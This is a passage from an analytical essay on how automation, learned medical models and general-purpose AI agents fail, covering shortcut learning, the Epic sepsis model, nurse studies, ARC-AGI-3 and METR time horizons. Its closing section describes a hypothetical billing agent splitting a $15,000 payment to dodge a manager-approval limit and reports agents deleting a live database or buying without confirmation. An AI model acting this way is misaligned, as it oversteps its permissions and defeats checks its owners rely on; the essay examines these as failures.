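| Accidents per million flights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine flights | 1 | 0.3 |
| Hard flights | 200 | 400 |
| All flights | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The total falls by 42 percent, even though hard flights become twice as risky. Their risk could rise because pilots get less practice. Mohrmann reports that one newer training route has cut trainees' flying time in small aircraft from 200 hours to 120.

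Hard flights are rare enough that the change still makes passengers safer overall. If more than about one flight in 290 were hard, the change would put them at greater risk.

Woods lists three reasons organizations give for not investing in recovery: serious trouble is rare, the record is improving, and bad responses come from people who break the rules. The airline could truthfully give the first two while its hard flights were getting worse.

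Software can also turn many separate accidents into one large one, because every copy has the same flaws. Suppose a taxi fleet with human drivers has 100 crashes a year. An automated fleet has 30, but once every 20 years, on average, a bad update causes another 500. Over the long run, the automated fleet averages 55 crashes a year, still far fewer than the human drivers. A five-year trial would have a 77 percent chance of missing the bad update and showing a 70 percent reduction. If the update caused 1,500 crashes instead, the automated fleet would average 105 a year, slightly worse than the human drivers. The trial would still have a 77 percent chance of showing a 70 percent reduction.

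## Do machine-learning systems fail differently from engineered automation?

A bad update can hit every car in a fleet at once, whether engineers wrote the software rule by rule or trained it on examples. But engineers write down how an autopilot should respond to its inputs, whereas a learned model gets its responses from training. Developers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training program sets the numbers so that the outputs match a large set of examples. Each model in this section does one job, such as finding tumors in scans, predicting which patients will become seriously ill or recognizing objects on a road.

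The case that learned models fail differently usually rests on a contrast like this:

| | Engineered control | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the competence envelope specified? | Engineers write down the intended conditions | The training data determine it, and nobody may know where it ends |
| Does leaving it trigger an alarm? | Often, because engineers test for known limits | Rarely, because the model answers whatever the input |
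| Do errors follow human ideas of difficulty? | Roughly, because people wrote the rules | Often not |
| Do copies fail together? | Yes, if they run the same code | Yes, if they are the same model |
| Does an update move the boundary? | Mostly where engineers changed the code | Possibly anywhere |

### Distribution shift

Training looks for a model $f$ with a low average error on its examples:

$$R(f) = \sum_x p(x)\,e_f(x)$$

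Here $p(x)$ is the share of training examples of type $x$, and $e_f(x)$ is the model's error on that type. If the examples include no foggy images, $p$ is zero for fog, so the model's mistakes in fog have no effect on training. The model may still work in fog, but training doesn't ensure that it will. This is why a distribution shift, such as a run of foggy days, can do so much damage.

A thermostat handles unfamiliar weather better than a model that reads medical scans handles unfamiliar images, because the thermostat keeps measuring the room temperature. The model gets no such feedback as it works, and the correct diagnosis may come weeks after its answer or never.

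A shift can also make a model less useful without making it worse at judging any individual patient. Suppose a model flags 60 percent of patients who have an infection and 10 percent of those who don't. In a hospital where 10 percent of patients are infected, 1,000 patients produce 60 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 40 percent of alerts are right. Where only 2 percent are infected, the same number of patients produce 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 11 percent are right.

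### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. Models learn shortcuts when something irrelevant correlates with the right answer in the training data.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) points out that in one public collection of brain scans, almost all the images without tumors come from a single source. Suppose a rule based on the look of that source's images is right 98 percent of the time, and a rule based on anatomy is right 90 percent. Training will favor the first. A test on other scans from the same collection will also show 98 percent accuracy, because those scans have the same link between source and diagnosis. If no scans at a new hospital look like that source's, the model will report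 a tumor in every patient there.

Researchers have found similar shortcuts in practice. One skin-cancer model relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists others, including chest drains in X-rays. A drain is a treatment, so a model that relies on drains may miss untreated patients. The same researchers had earlier found that models diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans used cues related to sex and race that nobody could see in the images.

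But a model can contain irrelevant information without using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pathology models on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centers. Several models grouped the images more by center than by biology. To find out whether a model relies on such a cue, researchers have to change the cue while keeping the disease the same, for instance by scanning the same tissue on two machines and comparing the model's answers.

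### Underspecification

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose a model estimates the severity of an eye disease from two signals, $a$ and $b$, which are equal in every training image:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 a + w_2 b$$

Any weights that add up to 1 give the same answers on those images, so no test on them can tell the resulting models apart. The random numbers at the start of training may therefore determine which weights the model ends up with. If a new camera raises $b$ by 2, a model with all its weight on $a$ is unaffected, one that splits the weight equally is off by 1, and one with all its weight on $b$ is off by 2.

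In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in real models. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting numbers. They also adapted one pretrained version of a larger network, BiT, 30 times. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary photographs and on heavily altered ones, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses.

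| Photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightened | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly identical scores on ordinary photographs but varied much more on some altered ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its scores on altered ones. But underspecification explains only the differences between copies. Pixelation lowered their scores by an average of 56 percentage points, and even a copy two standard deviations above average would have lost about 51.

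The team found the same pattern in ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease. Two of them had nearly the same calibration on four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on a fifth type that was not in the training data.

Underspecification and the brain-scan shortcut need different remedies. The shortcut improves the test score, so retraining on the same data will probably reproduce it. In an underspecified problem, a sound model may score just as well as a flawed one, so developers who have a test that distinguishes them can choose the sound model without losing accuracy.

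### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, a large supplier of US hospital records software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the first version using 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

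Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67 percent), according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. It still produced alerts for 18 percent of hospitalized patients, or about 6,900, of whom 843 (roughly one in eight) had sepsis.

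Researchers often summarize the performance of such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. NHLBI misleadingly describes this as 63 percent effective at detecting sepsis early, when the model detected only 33 percent of cases.

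In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted it as starting when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, much as the skin-cancer model picked up a surgeon's ink. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

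The definition and timing of sepsis changed along with the hospital, so the drop to 0.63 doesn't measure distribution shift alone. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. The drop also isn't a clear case of brittleness, because nobody recorded a sudden collapse in performance. The model may have been this weak at Michigan from its first day, and doctors needed a special study to find out.

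### Version 2

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested tuned versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
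| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This was an improvement on the first version, whose AUC in the same four systems was 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital can't safely copy another's settings. At Emory's cutoff of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have indicated a problem.

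The last row covers patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned second version on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. It had an AUC of 0.86 by the usual method, which uses only each patient's highest score. For patients with sepsis, that score comes from the eight hours before sepsis began. For patients without sepsis, it comes from the whole stay, which is typically short and so leaves little time for a false alarm.

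When the researchers instead checked predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alert, as hospitals often do to reduce the number of alerts, lowered the AUC to 0.53. A false alert could mute a later correct one. The model was the same in all three calculations, so a buyer needs to know how a supplier calculated its figure.

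Neither 2026 study measured whether the model helped patients. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, reports that a learned warning system called CONCERN shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5 percent compared with usual care.

Evidence of this quality is still unusual. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models for intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies had tested a model on outside data and that tests on new patients as they arrived were rare.

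### How well does the contrast hold?

Engineered automation and machine-learning systems can both fail without warning, but for different reasons. Among engineered systems, China Airlines 006's autopilot used up its reserve of control without an alert, and Qantas 72's computers acted on false data. An autopilot masks a problem by making larger corrections, so engineers can measure how much reserve it has left. A machine-learning system that reads scans does no extra work on an unfamiliar image, so its developers have to rely on confidence scores and detectors for unfamiliar inputs, which also miss some cases.

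How abruptly a system fails doesn't distinguish machine learning from engineered automation either. NATS's flight-plan software stopped completely because of one flight plan, while BiT lost only 14 percentage points of accuracy on heavily brightened photographs. But ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy on pixelated photographs. Whether a machine-learning model loses accuracy gradually therefore depends on the model and on what has changed in its input.

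Engineered systems also make mistakes that people rarely would. A human dispatcher would be unlikely to confuse Deauville in France with Devil's Lake in North Dakota, or to lose a squawk code because a message arrived in the wrong millisecond. Learned models make such mistakes more broadly, because they can do badly on ordinary cases that people find easy. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers do, yet three of them drove into a freeway construction zone. Parts of the software other than perception may have caused those errors.

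Identical copies fail together in both kinds of system, as NATS's backup did. Retraining a model gives copies that differ somewhat but still share many errors. D'Amour's team also tested their networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51 percent of the images and agreed on 49 percent. Each copy was right on about 26 percent, so at least 23 of the 49 percent must have been shared wrong answers. A vote among such copies, like the A330's vote among airspeed probes, would catch some errors but accept those that most copies share.

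Machine learning differs most from engineered automation in how it is specified. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that safety engineers specify what data they need, while machine-learning developers mostly assume that somebody has already collected it. A specification doesn't guarantee safety. NATS had described the condition that its software mishandled in 2023, but engineers could compare the code with that description and find what was missing. A trained network has no equivalent line of code to check, though developers can still learn some of its limits by testing, as Epic did with the first hour of care.

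Updates to machine-learning models are harder to judge than updates to engineered software. A small change to engineered software can have distant effects, as when the FAA's network upgrade stopped flights nationwide, but engineers know which lines they changed. Retraining can change any of a model's answers. If a developer had replaced one of the eye-disease models with the other, tests on the four familiar cameras would have shown almost no difference, but clinics with the fifth camera would have received a noticeably different model.

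### Nurses and misleading predictions

Hospitals usually expect a nurse or doctor to catch a model's mistakes. In 2025 Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published an experiment on how well this works, which they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, and with both. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the rest.

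Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. The loss can exceed 100 percent because the researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. For example, if unaided nurses rate emergencies 3 points higher on average than other cases, a 100 percent loss removes the difference, and a 120 percent loss leaves emergencies rated 0.6 points lower.

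The notes did little to protect people from a bad prediction, even when the highlighted data did not support it. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had.

The researchers argue for testing people and machines together because separate tests would have been misleading here. The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, and when the nurses used it, they got those cases wrong too. They didn't reliably recognize when a prediction was right or wrong. A manager who saw only separate test results might have expected the nurses to catch the algorithm's errors.

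The team also argues for testing on cases of varying difficulty and reporting the results separately, because an average can hide the worst cases. For example, if a tool improves performance by 60 percent in nine cases out of ten and worsens it by 108 percent in the tenth (the midpoint of each range), the average is a 43 percent improvement, which makes the tool look clearly worth buying.

The experiment has important limits. Nearly all the participants were students, and they judged records of past patients instead of people they could examine. The researchers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but the 12 licensed nurses in the experiment are too few to settle that. The result isn't specific to machine learning. Inaccurate information from an icing aid made pilots do worse than they did with no aid, and a badly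 written rule could produce the same red bar.

### Measuring recovery

The nursing study showed how performance varied with the quality of the predictions, but not whether people recover when a reliable tool becomes unreliable. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a stress test for this. The researcher measures how well people perform, makes the AI's advice worse in a controlled way, and tracks how far their performance drops and whether it recovers.

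Liu tried the measure on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In one, people chose chess moves with advice that was good 80 percent of the time for 20 trials and only 20 percent of the time for the next 10. Among people who experienced this drop:

| Trials | Good moves | Share of earlier performance |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 69.6% | 100% |
| 21–25 | 20.8% | 30% |
| 26–30 | 32.8% | 47% |

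Averaging the last two rows gives a retention score of about 0.385. The moves people chose before seeing the advice did not worsen as sharply, so the advice was probably the cause. Someone who followed every suggestion after the change would have made good moves about 20 percent of the time, which suggests that most people kept following the advice at first. Only about 8 percent of the participants Liu analyzed individually returned to at least 90 percent of their earlier performance, though they had just ten trials to do so.

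Experience may help people resist misleading advice, but it doesn't fully protect them. When dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience saw misleading advice, their accuracy fell from 51 to 44 percent. In a separate study of nonexperts judging art, accuracy fell from 51 to 34 percent. The tasks were too different to compare the two declines directly.

Someone could do well when given misleading advice by ignoring all advice. In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, so Liu wants researchers to report performance in both cases. Teaching people to judge their own performance more accurately may not be enough to help them handle misleading advice. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial improved the self-assessments of people who had misjudged their performance, but participants did no better when the advice was misleading.

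The proposal is at an early stage, as Liu collected no new data and had already inspected these datasets while developing the method. Liu also suggests testing whole teams, because a shared model can mislead everyone at once, but gives no data on how often that happens. A hospital could find out by giving everyone on a simulated ward the same misleading prediction and counting how often someone catches it.

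## Does general-purpose AI escape brittleness?

A sepsis model can only score patients for sepsis, but a general-purpose AI, such as a large language model, can attempt jobs its developers never listed. This is possible because users describe the job in ordinary words. Developers also build agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An agent takes a step, reads the result and chooses another step, until it finishes the job or stops without finishing.

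### The case that it does

A script that looks for a column by name stops when a supplier renames the column. An agent doing the same job could read the new heading, infer from the numbers below it that the column contains prices, and carry on. In Ashby's terms, the agent can produce new responses as it needs them instead of relying, as the script does, on a fixed stock written in advance.

Agents can do this with much harder problems than a renamed column. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model playing unfamiliar puzzle games in a setup that let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

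Agents also recover well from technical faults. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and deliberately caused errors in the agents' tools with a probability of 20 percent. Most models did nearly as well as without the errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced a widely used measure of what agents can do, attributes agents' progress mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

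If agents can do this generally, they avoid the main weakness of repairing automation after each failure, which is the delay. NATS needed 21 days to install corrected flight-plan software in 2023. An agent might work around a comparable fault on its own within minutes.

### What would prove Woods wrong?

Woods has heard similar promises since 1987, and he answers that each advance turns out to have brittle limits too. But his lecture abstract cites the Columbia accident and the collapse of the Texas power system as examples, and neither involved general-purpose AI. Repeated disappointments are a reason to be skeptical of the next promise, but they aren't evidence about how the new systems behave.

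Part of his claim also can't be refuted, because even an agent with an enormous range of competence has an edge somewhere. The testable part is that performance collapses suddenly at that edge and that people supply the missing capacity.

To refute that, someone other than the developer would have to choose events that the system had not encountered, and run it without human help. The system's performance would have to decline gradually, or it would have to stop and ask for help in time. It would have to do this across many kinds of event, because a system can handle one surprise by luck. Researchers would also need to count how often people rescue the system in ordinary use. If agents took on more work while needing fewer and fewer rescues, it would be hard to maintain that people were still the source of the extra capacity.

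For a test to settle whether general-purpose AI escapes brittleness, critics and enthusiasts would have to agree beforehand on the events and the passing score. Otherwise, critics can say that any event the agent handled must have been inside its competence envelope, and enthusiasts can say that the next model will handle the events it didn't.

Woods's theory could also hold even if he is wrong about the machines. He says that systems need graceful extensibility to survive, and that designers can build it into autonomous systems. An agent that writes its own maze solver may be a small example of a machine with some graceful extensibility.

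It helps to ask separately whether the envelope is wider, whether its edge is easier to predict, and whether failure beyond it is milder, because progress on one can come with a setback on another. For example, a car that can drive in light snow has a wider envelope than one that can't, but it is more likely to be on a mountain road when the snow gets heavy.

### Is the envelope wider?

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that Astra played, is fairly close to the test needed to check Woods's claim. Players get no instructions, so they must explore each game to find out its rules and goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs to complete a level, compared with the median for people who completed it.

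When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent, according to a revised version of the foundation's paper. In September, Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games, but Astra's score is for a set that ARC Prize mostly keeps private.

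This is strong evidence of a wider envelope, but ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. Developers also had six months to study 25 public games, so the model may have been familiar with the format even though the private games were new to it.

Software work provides evidence from longer tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same ones. It then estimates each model's 50 and 80 percent time horizons, the lengths of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50 and 80 percent of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours as of April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude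 Mythos Preview. The median expert in the institute's survey had expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

The envelope has grown unevenly. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the measure's creators, reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

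### The software around the model

A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out the actions it chooses. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep the notes it writes for itself. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

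| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

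OpenAI had found a similar effect with Sol in July. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

OpenAI can fairly call this a handicap, since a person who forgot her plans after every move would play badly too. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning preserved, so the standard harness puts them in unfamiliar conditions. But those conditions are a distribution shift, and the models' scores fell sharply under them. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to cope with them.

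Astra may already cope better than Sol. Without the extra memory, Sol kept about 35 percent of its score and Astra kept about 63 percent. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different games. Astra's score with the adapter was also near the maximum, so it may understate the model's ability.

The table also shows that good software can hide a weakness. With the adapter, Astra scores between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every effort setting, so a company testing it that way might conclude that the setting hardly matters. If the company later moved to a simpler harness, scores would differ by up to 45 points between settings.

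Other software changes matter much less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved its tests to a new system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50 percent horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Those changes are small compared with the margins of error, and the horizons of three models that METR ran on its newer tasks in both systems differed by only a few minutes. Presumably neither system lacked anything the models relied on as heavily as their memory. An agent's envelope therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and a company that changes either one should test the combination again.

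### Is the edge easier to predict?

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4 and described its abilities as a "jagged frontier". The consultants did better with the AI on tasks within its abilities. On a task the researchers had chosen to be just beyond its abilities, consultants with the AI were more likely to get the answer wrong than those without it. People couldn't easily tell from how hard a task looked whether GPT-4 could do it.

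Lexin Zhou and colleagues were more pessimistic in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Larger models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers, but also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that older models had avoided. The researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for users to trust the models completely.

Both studies used models that are now far out of date. To see whether the frontier is still jagged, it helps to look closely at METR's horizons. METR assumes that the probability $p$ of completing a task depends on its length $t$:

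$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon:

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column is the first horizon divided by the second.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
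|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long.

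A large gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is evidence against brittleness, because it means that success declines gradually as tasks get longer. A machine that completed every task under ten hours and failed every longer one would have the same horizon at both levels. For Opus 4.5, halving the task length from 4.9 hours to about 2.5 raises the predicted success rate only from 50 to 63 percent.

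An AI model's average success rate can decline gradually as tasks get longer, even if it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It completed about a third of them every time and another third never, and its results on the rest varied. The length of a task in this range was therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-5 would complete it.

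That is less of a problem for someone who can easily check the results. A user who ran each of those tasks several times and kept a correct answer would complete about two-thirds of them. A user who needed the first answer to be right every time could rely on GPT-5 for only one-third of the tasks, and would need to know which ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* accordingly makes its optimistic case about software work that is easy and cheap to verify.

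### How much of the gap is real?

Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they are not separate measurements, and a model that improves can get a lower 50 percent horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, so the ratio between them dropped from about 10 to less than 4.5. This happened because the curve no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks and could fall more steeply.

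Opus 4.6's unusually large ratio therefore seems to depend heavily on its failures at easy tasks. Those failures are real, and they suggest that Zhou's finding still holds in a milder form. But the ratio isn't a good way to rank models for reliability. METR best predicted results on tasks it had left out when it assumed that all models had the same slope.

Errors in the task lengths could also make a sharp limit look like a gradual decline. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and many long tasks have no human times. Suppose a model completed every task under eight hours and failed every longer one. If some six-hour tasks were labeled as twelve hours and some twelve-hour tasks as six, the model would appear to fail some six-hour tasks and complete some twelve-hour ones.

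The 80 percent figure is also less stable than it looks. In December 2025, METR announced a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes (reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*). After METR changed its tasks and corrected its method, the 50 percent figure hardly changed, but the 80 percent figure rose to 49 minutes. One commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* judged that estimates of 80 percent horizons still depend mostly on the statistician's starting assumptions.

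A company can't use either figure to decide whether to leave an agent unsupervised on work that must almost always be right. The formula would put Opus 4.5's 99 percent horizon at less than a minute, but METR says it can't fit such high success rates to its data. To do that, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The rule of three gives a similar number: even after 300 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

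### The same task, a different result

Given the same inputs in the same state, an autopilot should respond the same way each time, but an AI agent may not. A task can therefore be inside the agent's envelope one day and outside it the next.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. One set contained 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and the other 26 airline customer-service tasks. They measured consistency as:

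$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task $t$. A task contributes 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both sets of tasks. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where a model allowed it, so ordinary users may see more variation.

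Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that consistent failure also scores well on the measure. An agent that completes each task 90 percent of the time scores 0.64, while one that always completes half the tasks and never completes the others scores 1. The second agent completes fewer tasks but is easier to plan around once someone knows which half it can do.

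The team also rephrased each task in five ways without changing its meaning, much as one customer might ask to "cancel my subscription" and another to "end my plan". The models differed widely in how well they handled the rewording, and the latest ones were only modestly better. Oddly, agents can recover from a broken tool but fail because of a synonym. One explanation is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can detect the problem, whereas a misread instruction produces no error message.

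*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports how well models follow instructions about the number of words in an answer. On a stricter measure based on ten variants of each prompt, GPT-5's score fell from 96 to 88 percent, while the smaller Qwen3-32B's fell from 83 to 40 percent. Strong models may therefore be much less sensitive to wording than weak ones, though these figures cover only one type of instruction. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that an agent can be consistent in ideal conditions and still be brittle when users phrase things differently, so a company should test both consistency and sensitivity to phrasing.

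Repeated tests would matter less if agents could say in advance which tasks they were likely to get wrong. Newer models are better at declining questions they can't answer, and Rabanser's team found that their stated confidence now matches their average success rate more closely. But a model can match its average without identifying its failures, like the camera that gave every pedestrian a score of 90 percent. It is harder for a model to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Recent models had generally improved at this on customer service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the newest were worse.

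*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* concluded in February 2025 that larger models did not seem to be closing the gap between capability and reliability. Rabanser's results, which include 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, support that conclusion, since reliability improved only slightly over 24 months and lagged behind accuracy. The results do not include Astra, and they cover only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each. It is probably somewhat easier to predict where models will fail than it was in 2023, but this predictability has improved much more slowly than the range of tasks they can handle has grown.

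### Is failure beyond the edge milder?

Many of an agent's failures do little harm, such as an unfinished draft or a program that doesn't run. In the customer-service tests, the newest models also broke far fewer rules than older ones. The rules included checking a customer's identity and not making unauthorized changes. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model judged the severity, so the ratings may contain errors.

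Because the team's safety score is an average, rare but serious violations can have little effect on it. The score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a serious one, such as exposing customers' data, in 1 percent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore left safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a separate requirement.

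Agents can also fail by trying a workaround when they can't do something, which older automation rarely did. When NATS's software couldn't process a flight plan, it shut down.

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. An invoice has no order number, so the payment system rejects it. The agent finds the number in an old email and pays the bill, which is what its owner wanted. The next invoice is for $15,000, and the system rejects it because anything above $10,000 needs a manager's approval. The agent splits it into two payments of $7,500. A script would have stopped both times. The same skill let the agent get past a fault in the first case and a safeguard in the second.

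People do this too. The nurse who took a heart drug from another patient's drawer bypassed a pharmacist's check, but he knew what the check was for and could weigh it against the patient's chest pain. An agent may have only an error message and an instruction to complete the task.

Rabanser and colleagues list two cases from 2025. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In 2026 agents exceeded their authorized scope in several more serious incidents. METR's *Featured Research* lists an independent investigation of one of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same incident led OpenAI to build a new test of how models behave when a task is difficult.

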